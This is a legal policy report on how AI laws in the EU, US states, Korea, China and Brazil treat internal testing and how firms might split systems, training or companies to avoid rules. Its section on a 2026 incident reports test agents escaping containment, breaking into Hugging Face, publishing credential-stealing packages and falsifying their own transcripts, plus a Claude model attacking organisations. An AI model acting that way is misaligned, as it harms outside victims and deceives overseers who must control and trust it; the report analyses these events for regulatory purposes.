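In South Korea, a company that only uses its own model is ordinarily not an operator, because it doesn't provide AI to anyone else. A company that already sells other AI products there is an operator, but it is less clear whether its duties extend to a very large model that it uses only internally. Official guidance excludes internal use for experiments and testing, which suggests that the duties don't extend to a model under evaluation.

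Brazil's bill exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. But its definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses a system for their own benefit, so the bill would probably cover routine internal use, such as a Brazilian bank using a credit-scoring system it built for its own loans.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public during the incident, and on a more powerful model that it had not released.

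| Law | Did it cover the agents or their models? | OpenAI's role | Was a report due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | GPT-5.6 Sol, very probably; the unreleased model, disputed | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Probably, if the Commission's wide reading of "serious incident" is right |
| California SB 53 | Only a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Large frontier developer | Uncertain |
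| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Not yet in effect | None at the time | No; from January 2027, as uncertain as in California |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Probably not, as an internal test | Operator only for products it supplies in Korea | Probably not |
| China, interim measures | No, without a service to the public in mainland China | None | No |
| Brazil PL 2338/2023 (bill) | Probably exempt as testing, if the bill were law | None today | No |

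European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI Broke into Hugging Face* treats the case as fairly simple under EU law, because Sol was a released product available in Europe and its provider had duties. But OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident had begun, though before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The unreleased model was mainly responsible for the attack, and OpenAI says it was "not intended for public release", so the reading based on a future launch would not cover it.

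Lawmakers and legal experts also disagree about the testing exemption. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exclusion of real-world testing applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. This definition describes tests that are meant to run outside a laboratory or simulation, but OpenAI had planned a contained test. A regulator would do better to argue that Article 2(8) exempts only testing activity, and that breaking into another company's computers isn't testing, regardless of what the agents were doing beforehand.

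Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents", but legislators defined that term for AI systems, before they added rules on models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in could plausibly count only as harm to property, and LawAI notes that "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

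The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models add "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model", such as cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers from "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. In support, it also cites the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed. Under the code, companies report serious breaches that their models helped to cause, directly or indirectly. LawAI adds that if Sol's part in the attack made a report necessary, a useful report would have to describe the unreleased model too.

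This is a sensible reading of what the reporting duty is for, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. OpenAI did report the break-in to the EU's AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI may have thought that incident too minor to report, or outside the Act, and the definition is uncertain enough to allow either view.

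OpenAI is a large frontier developer under California's SB 53, but LawAI notes that public data does not show whether the unreleased model's training passed 10^26 operations. If neither model passed that threshold, SB 53 required no report.

If at least one did, only the deception category could apply, because the other three require injury or enormous damage. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the test was not designed to elicit this. They thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to prove. They wrote in July, before it was widely known that some agents had falsified their own transcripts, which makes deception much easier to show. Increased catastrophic risk is still hard to prove, because the break-in caused no injuries and limited financial damage,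 which is far short of fifty deaths.

A mandatory report would have given California little information because, as LawAI notes, the developer only has to date the incident, describe it briefly, explain why it is reportable and state whether the model was in internal use. The state's Executive Order N-9-26 calls for a wider definition that covers incidents like this one. LawAI recommends making autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's controls reportable even if no one is harmed. It also recommends covering all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the compute threshold.

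### Brussels and California respond

OpenAI's duties as a provider already applied in July, but the Commission could not investigate or impose fines until 2 August, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. OpenAI could therefore contest a fine for what it did before that date. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the end of July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

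The Commission's first requests for information, in August, covered security and copyright at several developers. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. Uuk writes that the further questions in November also concerned reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

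The Commission can make such requests under Article 91, which lets it demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. It can check whether they meet their Article 55 duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. Both companies have models on the EU market, so the Commission may not have to prove that an unreleased model is covered. It could argue instead that a company mismanaged the risks of a released one.

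Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the replies. A company found in breach could be fined up to 3% of its annual sales.

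Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September a Commission spokesperson mentioned a stronger power, to "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall would do little about a model that has never left its maker's servers. If the Act covers such a model, an order to reduce the risk would matter more.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). This allegation concerns the care OpenAI took beforehand, so it does not depend on whether the break-in was a "critical safety incident". California's AB 316 may also stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted autonomously. Prosecutors could also try the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but LawAI warns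 that courts would first have to resolve difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility.

### Whether to exempt internal research

The best reason for an exemption is that safety research involves making models behave dangerously. The AI Act requires adversarial testing of systemic-risk models, and a test with the safeguards on can miss what a model is able to do. Companies might run fewer experiments if each one needed as much paperwork as a product launch. Reporting rules can also discourage safety work. Arnold and Llerena point out that if only a risk assessment triggers a report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company has a reason to skip them or do them badly.

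*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish models or code alongside their papers may be liable under the Act, although legislators promised not to interfere with science. This supports a clearer exemption for publishing research but has little bearing on a company that runs a powerful model privately.

Frontier companies' internal models are often more capable than their public ones and may run with fewer safeguards, which is a reason not to exempt them. Governments that see only released models can fall further behind AI development, especially if companies use the internal ones to speed up their own research. An exemption for unreleased products also rests on the assumption that they can't harm outsiders, which is reasonable for a prototype in a sealed laboratory but much less so for an agent that can get onto the internet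 on its own.

A legislator could exempt experiments from the duties that apply to releases and still require companies to report escapes and attacks. LawAI suggests extending EU reporting requirements to internal models that have a foreseeable and substantial effect in the EU, and perhaps shielding companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation regulators do. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for less urgent matters, so that staff can deal with an incident before reporting it.

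LawAI wants California to require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because a company can report only what it notices. Hugging Face, for example, detected the July break-in itself and announced it five days before OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible.

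## Splitting systems, training, companies and markets

The definitions in AI laws mostly apply to one thing at a time, such as a system, a model, a company or a sale in one territory. If a company divides that thing, which is called decomposition, each part may fall outside the definition even though the parts together do what the whole would have done. A company can divide one decision among several AI tools, training among several models, or revenue among several firms. It can also use a licence to keep one market separate from the rest. Companies also divide products for ordinary engineering and business reasons, so a rule against decomposition can affect firms that weren't trying to avoid the law.

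### Four exceptions for minor tasks

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists recruitment as a sensitive use, so a system intended for it is normally high-risk. Article 6(3) has four exceptions for systems that do only a minor part of such work, and a system needs to meet only one. The examples below come from the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026.

| Exception | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
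|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as more or less useful to the official who decides |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Checking a person's decision and offering a substantially different one |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Auditing anonymised hiring decisions for bias | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new outcome |
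| (d) A preparatory task | Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

The Commission reads all four narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A system that profiles people doesn't qualify for any of them. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Simply grouping people by age or height doesn't necessarily count. A system that audits hiring decisions loses its exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

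Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. They must record the system's purpose, the exception they rely on and their reasons, including why the system doesn't profile anyone. They must also register the system in an EU database, where an employer can check the claim before buying. This year's amendment to the Act simplifies registration, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

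### A recruiting pipeline in three parts

Suppose the recruiting firm splits its agent into three products and sells them separately. A parser turns each CV into a row of dates, degrees and job titles. A summariser writes three sentences about each applicant, and a ranker puts the applicants in order. The firm claims a different exception for each product.

The parser has a good claim to be doing a narrow procedural task. The European Commission exempts a similar system, which organises information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search. (The draft describes this as a narrow procedural task but cites the exception for preparatory tasks, apparently by mistake.)

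The summariser is harder to classify, and the draft has no example of one. The firm would call the software's work preparatory, since a person reads the summaries before deciding anything. The Commission accepts that software may be preparatory if it converts files or sorts degrees into standard categories, but not if it assesses how well a candidate fits the job. A summary falls between these, because the software selects what to leave out. The firm's claim is plausible if the software writes that an applicant worked in warehouses for six years. But if it writes that the applicant has solid experience for the role, it is evaluating a person, which is very probably profiling.

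The ranker has the weakest claim to an exception. It wouldn't count as improving a completed human activity even if recruiters first sorted the applicants roughly by hand. Such an improvement can't materially change the result, and moving an applicant from 8th place to 60th can mean they don't get an interview. The ranker also evaluates people, which is profiling, and that rules out all four exceptions anyway.

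The firm would still gain from the split, because only the ranker would need the full high-risk testing, and the firm could test it on clean, structured data. Suppose the parser doesn't recognise some foreign universities and leaves the degree field blank for one in three foreign graduates. The ranker treats a blank as no degree, as its designers intended, so it passes its own test. But together the two products mark those graduates down even though they have degrees.

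### The single-system rule

Paragraphs 75, 76 and 90 of the European Commission's draft are meant to prevent this. If several AI systems form part of a larger one, and their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision", they count as a single system for classification. A module then loses any exception that would apply to it alone. The rule also covers agents that work through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

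Under this rule the three recruiting products are one high-risk system, because the firm designed the parser and the summariser to feed the ranker. The firm would have to test them together, and a test with real foreign CVs should reveal the blank fields. A function can stay exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the decision. For example, a module that only emails applicants to confirm receipt could stay exempt.

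The rule also makes it less useful to move the ranking into an ordinary spreadsheet formula. The formula is not AI and would still be outside the Act, but the data that an AI system extracts for it determines the order of the list, so the firm could hardly claim that the system plays no part in the decision.

Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, calls the rule a particularly helpful signal as agentic products become more common. BSA, a software trade association, objects in a 2026 position paper on the draft guidelines that a company that makes a harmless component could acquire high-risk duties because a customer it doesn't control built the component into a hiring tool. BSA wants the guidelines to follow Article 25, which makes whoever changes a system's purpose the provider.

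The wording of paragraph 90 gives this objection some support. It classifies a system as high-risk if it "forms part of a complex system" that influences such decisions, but doesn't specify who must have combined the parts. Suppose another company made the parser to catalogue library documents, and the recruiting firm then built it into the ranker. Read literally, paragraph 90 could make the library company's product high-risk, although the Act judges a system by the purpose its provider intended. The Commission could solve this by limiting the rule to whoever configures the combination. The parser's maker would still have its existing duty to agree in writing what help it will give.

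BSA also complains that "material influence" has no reliable limit. The Commission exempts interview-scheduling software as purely logistical. But if the software gives the earliest slots to the top-ranked applicants, and the manager hires the first good candidate, the schedule affects who gets the job.

The Commission's guidelines are still a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* notes that the Act required the Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026. The draft came out more than three months after that deadline.

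### Penalties for the wrong classification

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can re-examine a system that its provider classified as not high-risk. Under Article 80 they can require the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and take corrective action. If an authority finds that the provider misclassified the system to circumvent those requirements, it can also impose a fine under Article 99.

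The maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A recruiting firm with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000, which may be less than the cost of properly testing three products. An order to withdraw the products could hurt the firm more than the fine.

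It may be hard to prove that a provider meant to circumvent the rules. Both sides can use the provider's written assessment as evidence. A firm that recorded a plausible reason for each exemption has a better defence against a fine, even if the authority rejects the reasoning and the firm has to comply from then on. Internal messages about splitting the product to avoid testing would weaken that defence considerably.

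### Four systems in one hospital

The single-system rule works best when one company has assembled the parts. CERRE's example of a hospital where one vendor's update affects another vendor's alarms involves four systems from different vendors. The hospital connected them through its clinical information system:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of surgery.
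- System B monitors vital signs during the operation and suggests doses of anaesthetic, with more caution for patients that A rated high-risk.
- System C watches patients on the ward and uses more sensitive alarms for the same high-risk group.
- System D helps staff allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate.

Each system has passed its own assessment, and the update to A stays within the limits of A's assessment, but nobody has tested B, C or D with A's new scores. Suppose the update moves 200 patients a year out of the high-risk group, and 20 of them deteriorate after surgery. B suggests less cautious doses for all 200. C would have caught 18 of the 20 in time with sensitive alarms, but it catches 14 with standard alarms. D relies on C, so it may suggest discharging some of the patients whose decline C missed.

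CERRE assumes that all four systems are already high-risk, so calling them one system would not change their tier. Software of this kind often counts as a medical device, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) deal with regulated products separately. Such products are high-risk under Article 6(1), and the exceptions for minor tasks don't apply to them. The difficulty is that someone needs to test the four systems together, and the draft's paragraphs on combined systems don't name anyone to do it.

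If one company had sold the four systems as a package, it would be the package's provider and would have to assess it. A regulator could argue that the hospital is also a provider, because it developed a combined system and put it into service for its own use. The hospital would reply that it bought four products and connected them as their instructions allow, so it is only a deployer and doesn't have to repeat the vendors' tests. The hospital's argument is stronger if B and C came with a setting for A's score, and weaker if the hospital's own engineers wrote the connection.

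Vendors must look beyond their own products to some extent. Article 72 requires a provider to monitor its high-risk system after sale, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. C's vendor should therefore eventually notice that its alarms are coming later, but some patients may have been harmed by then. CERRE finds that the Act largely doesn't specify when companies must tell each other about changes. The Act also leaves open who is responsible for the combination.

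The hospital is the natural candidate because it is the only party that can see all four systems. Before accepting A's update, it could run last year's patient records through the new version and count how many of C's alarms would have come later or not at all. A small hospital may lack the staff for this. For now, its best protection is probably a contract that requires each vendor to announce updates in advance and help with the tests.

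### Dividing the training

The single-system rule concerns what AI systems are used for. It doesn't add up training compute, which the EU and the US states count separately for each model.

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and makes three copies. It then trains one copy on programming, one on law and one on science, using another 3 × 10^24 FLOP for each. A small program sends each question to the most suitable copy, so customers see a single chatbot. The developer has used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total. If it had used all of that to train one model, the EU would presume systemic risk, because the total is above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But the count for each copy includes only its own training and the base model's, which makes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so all three are below the threshold. If the developer used ten times as much compute at each step, the same arrangement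 would keep all three copies below the threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

EU law partly addresses this. If the developer merged the three copies into one set of weights, it would have to count the compute behind all of them. A regulator could also argue that the copies and the routing program are one model. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, sends each token to a few specialised groups of weights, and engineers treat it as one model because DeepSeek trained the parts together. The AI Act doesn't define "model", so a court would have to decide whether the copies and the program count as one. The Commission can place a model in the upper tier even if it is below the threshold, but it would have to show that an individual copy was capable enough, and each copy may be weaker than the combination.

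Distillation creates a similar problem, because the EU doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher model. A developer could keep a very large teacher on its own servers and sell only the small distilled model in the EU. The Act might not cover the teacher, depending on how courts read the disputed provisions on internal use.

The American frontier laws are harder to avoid this way, because a developer that has trained the teacher model is a frontier developer even if it keeps that model private. But the developer does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases the smaller model.

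### Dividing the company

The $500 million revenue test in California, New York and Illinois counts affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a subsidiary that earns nothing. In California, an affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it.

California's definition doesn't specify how large a stake amounts to control. A cloud company that owns 30% of a developer and supplies all its chips may not be an affiliate, and if it isn't, its revenue doesn't count.

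A developer can also sell part of its business. Suppose it earns $700 million a year, including $300 million from an app. If it moves the app to a sister company, the combined revenue is still $700 million. If it sells the app to independent investors and licenses its model to them for $80 million a year, its own revenue falls to $480 million. After a full calendar year at that level, the developer, now a smaller company, would no longer have the heavier duties, even though its model is no safer.

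California and New York add up affiliates' revenue but not their compute. Two subsidiaries of one parent could therefore split a model's training and argue, as two unrelated companies could, that neither used 10^26 operations itself. A court might well reject this argument and treat the parent as the developer, particularly if the same engineers worked on both runs. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding up affiliates' compute too.

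Several uses on the EU's high-risk list concern public authorities, such as deciding who qualifies for benefits. An authority might hand that work to a private contractor, so the list also covers companies acting on an authority's behalf. The European Commission says this is meant to prevent circumvention. But an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is acting on its own behalf, so its system doesn't count as a high-risk law enforcement system.

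### Excluding the EU by licence

A model's maker can try to avoid all EU duties with a licence that forbids use of the model in the EU. If the weights are free to download, another company can still build the model into a product and sell it in Paris. The maker could then argue that it never placed the model on the EU market, which would leave the model without a provider.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, if another company builds a model into a system and places that system on the EU market, the model's maker is still its provider, even if it supplied the model to that company outside the EU. The exception is when the maker has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, including the use of its model in products for that market. The company that places the system on the EU market then counts as the model's provider.

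This could place heavy duties on the recruiting firm, whose model has systemic risk. Under an ordinary licence, the maker keeps the model duties, because the firm's fine-tuning is far below the one-third threshold. Under a licence that clearly excludes the EU, the firm would have to notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks, report serious incidents and document training that it didn't carry out. It would probably be breaching the licence as well, so a well-advised firm would choose another model.

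The rule ensures that a model inside an EU product has a provider, but it can give the duties to the company least able to perform them. The model's maker escapes them by adding a clause that excludes the EU, which it may never enforce. A regulator could doubt whether the exclusion is clear if the maker also advertises the model to European customers. But if a maker actually keeps its model out of the EU, Europeans don't get the product and are less exposed to its risks.

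Keeping a product off the EU market is a less effective way to avoid the AI Act for AI systems than for models, because the Act also covers systems abroad if their output is used in the EU. A firm can't avoid the Act by running a system in Texas that ranks job applicants and sending the shortlist to an employer in Paris.

### Colorado, South Korea, China and Brazil

In these four places, the provisions that bear on decomposition are mostly ordinary definitions, rather than rules aimed at avoidance like California's affiliate test.

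Colorado's duties don't depend on training compute, so a company gains nothing there by dividing its training. It might gain more by dividing a decision among several products, because it could claim that an individual uses its parser or summariser solely to organise or summarise information for human review, which Colorado exempts. But anyone who makes a component meant for a covered tool is a developer, and a firm that designed both products to feed its own ranker could hardly claim not to know their purpose. If three unconnected companies made the parts and an employer joined them, the makers of the parser and summariser might have no duties. A company that does no business in Colorado is also outside the act, although an employer there would still have to notify applicants if it used the company's tool.

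In South Korea, the compute threshold applies to each model's cumulative training, so the arrangement with three copies could work there too. An employer that buys three tools from different vendors and connects them for its own hiring is ordinarily a "user", so nobody has a duty to test the combination. The AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A foreign company that knowingly serves Korean customers can't avoid the Act by being abroad, but it is less clear whether the Act applies if the company's licence forbids use in Korea and customers ignore the ban.

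China's interim measures have no size thresholds to stay under. Separating the model from the app may not avoid the rules either, because a company that supplies its model only through an API can still be a provider. The authorities can have a foreign service blocked if it reaches users in mainland China without complying.

Under Brazil's bill, an employer that connects three purchased tools would probably remain a deployer, because deployers may configure the systems they use. An employer that pays a contractor to combine the three into one system might be a developer if it uses the result in a service under its own name.

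## Evidence on whether companies are avoiding the rules

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a company splitting up an AI system, a training run or itself to escape an AI law. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, catalogued ways a firm could comply with the wording of the EU's AI Act while defeating its purpose. They found "little documentation" of firms doing this, and often had to argue from precedents in other fields. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that companies aren't avoiding the rules, because most of the records that would reveal such a case don't exist yet.

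### What would prove it

An investigator would have to show that a company changed how it builds or sells its product, that it did so because of the law, and that the people affected face as much risk as before. Suppose the recruiting firm had split its agent into a separate parser, summariser and ranker. Old design documents would establish the change, and an email recommending the split as a way to avoid testing would establish the motive. Without the email, the firm could say it split the agent because some customers only wanted the parser. Someone would also have to run the same CVs through the old agent and the new products to see whether the same bias appeared in both.

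Yew and colleagues use a looser test because they are predicting behaviour rather than proving it. The conduct must be lawful, run against the Act's intent and offer the firm some benefit over complying. They cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and add up to 17% to development costs. At the €400,000 upper limit, a recruiting firm with a turnover of €2 million would spend more than six times the largest fine it could face for breaching a provider's duties. That would give the firm an incentive to avoid the rules, but it is not evidence that any firm has done so.

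One of the precedents cited shows how hard it can be to determine motive. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that the rules didn't cover. But plant breeders had used radiation for decades before the rules existed, so many of them would have done the same anyway.

### New York City's hiring law

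The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is the best-studied example of a law whose definition lets companies decide whether they are covered. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

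New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. All three depend on the employer's internal process, so one employer may need an audit when another using the same tool does not.

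Suppose an employer gives the recruiting agent's score a weight of 40%, and experience and an interview 30% each. The law covers the agent. If the employer changes the weights to 32%, 34% and 34%, the law no longer covers it, though most applicants would probably rank in much the same order. The rule might even encourage employers to use several tools instead of one. An employer could buy one tool that scores skills and another that scores personality, and give each a weight of 30% and the recruiter's own judgement 40%. Software would then determine 60% of the result, although neither score would outweigh the recruiter's judgement. The city could argue that the two scores are a single output, but it would first have to find out about the weights.

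For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for employers' audits and notices in autumn 2023, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, checking its website and its pages on two recruitment sites. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about shops and warehouses.

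These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also be looking for an auditor, or have posted the audit where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

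The researchers also asked employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. This fits the suspicion that employers use the definition to avoid the law, but some of the 23 may well have been right. The students also found notices in which employers said they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool wasn't covered.

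Another employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but kept them out of hiring for New York jobs in order to comply. The company openly changed its behaviour because of the law, but this isn't arbitrage, because applicants for New York jobs no longer faced the tool or its risks. A legislator might still regret that employers respond this way. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported employers backing away because of the law.

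The unpublished audits are more troubling. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below it. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

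If the auditors are right, those employers were breaking the law rather than finding a way around it. They had a financial motive, since the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could be used as evidence in a discrimination suit that costs far more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for well over a year and by November 2024 had found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap suggests that the law reaches a small part of automated hiring. It doesn't show how many companies are breaking the law, because not all such software ranks people and not every employer gives the ranking decisive weight. Gerchick and colleagues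 also cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped the definition while the city was still writing its rules, and companies have less need to avoid a definition if they have already had it narrowed.

### The state audit and what has changed since

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies' published audits and found at least 17 potential violations, DLA Piper reports. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools did not reach the department in charge.

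Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that all 32 companies were already known to have published audits. The city had therefore not checked employers that considered themselves exempt. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the city no power to investigate without a complaint, but the state auditors concluded that the city had this power and rarely used it.

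The city accepted ten of the auditors' thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better and to consult technical experts, but it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. The city said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the department mostly waits for complaints and loses many of them, so it would be unlikely to see such evidence even if it existed.

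The city may be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, which might finally show how many employers use them. Neither change alters the 2021 definition. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described a regime that often relies on employers to identify themselves.

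Connecticut's new law, which takes effect for hiring tools in October 2027, leaves employers less room to avoid it. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, it covers a tool whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision. An employer couldn't avoid the law just by giving the score slightly less weight than the interview, though the employer would still be the first to judge whether the score is a substantial factor. Although its definition is wider, the law requires less of employers, who must give notice but don't need an audit.

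### Licences that exclude the EU

Some companies have openly kept AI models out of Europe. Meta does not license the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 family (September 2024) or Llama 4 (April 2025) to people living in the EU or companies based there. Tencent's licence for its video generator HunyuanVideo (December 2024) excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

The details of Meta's terms fit concerns about data protection law better than avoidance of the AI Act. In July 2024 Meta blamed unpredictable EU regulation, and Axios reported that the company's difficulty was with data protection law, which restricts training on Europeans' posts and photos, rather than with the AI Act. Meta's choice of models supports this. Two months before Llama 3.2, it released Llama 3.1 405B with no such exclusion, although that text model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's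 systemic-risk threshold. If Meta had been worried mainly about the Act, it would have had more reason to withhold the large text model than the smaller ones that read images.

The wording would also be a poor way to avoid the Act. Meta's terms allow people in the EU to use products that companies elsewhere build on these models. That isn't the clear exclusion described in the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, so Meta would probably remain the provider if an American company sold such a product in Paris. Both sets of terms predate the guidelines, so Meta's lawyers can't have drafted them with that test in mind.

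Tencent's licence comes closer to a full exclusion because it also forbids using the model's output in the excluded territories. The licence gives no reason for excluding them. The EU's AI Act may have been part of the reason, but the United Kingdom has no general AI statute, and South Korea had not yet passed its AI Basic Act when Tencent released the model. All three have strict data protection laws. Tencent could have been worried about those laws or about copyright, or it could have wanted to avoid paying for legal advice in markets that mattered little to it.

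The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) calls the Act a possible "open-ended risk" for system providers outside the EU, because they may be unable to control where their output ends up. A small American company might reasonably block European customers for that reason alone, without changing its product.

### Delayed launches and open opposition

The best-known delays in releasing AI products in the EU had stated causes other than the AI Act. Google delayed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard until July 2023 after the Irish data protection authority raised questions. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and it released them there in spring 2025. Both releases came before the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025.

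Companies' explanations may not be reliable. A firm that split a product to escape testing would want to hide its legal motive, but a firm that delays a launch may want to exaggerate the role of regulation. Blaming regulation puts pressure on politicians and sounds better than admitting to a poor translation or a shortage of servers. Apple and Meta have both campaigned against EU digital rules.

Meta has also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, the marketing news site PPC Land reported in 2025. Refusing the code doesn't avoid the law, because the Act's duties apply to Meta either way. xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's first AI act doesn't avoid the law either. Both companies opposed the rules publicly and didn't change their products.

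None of these licences or delays is known to have involved dividing a system.

### What lawyers and others expect

Published compliance advice shows that companies are thinking about where the boundaries lie. Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, tells clients to draft sales materials, contracts and instructions carefully and to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses, unless they intend to sell a high-risk system. The appliedAI Institute's *The hidden first step of AI Act compliance* warns that a company that draws the boundary of its system too broadly may apply the high-risk requirements to more components than necessary.

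An honest firm could follow both pieces of advice. The maker of a scheduling tool should not advertise it for ranking applicants, and a company with one high-risk module need not treat its whole office software as high-risk. But a firm could also use the advice to relabel a tool that ranks applicants as a "candidate organiser". The advice is evidence that firms have a motive to avoid the rules, but it doesn't show that any firm has changed how it describes or divides its products to do so.

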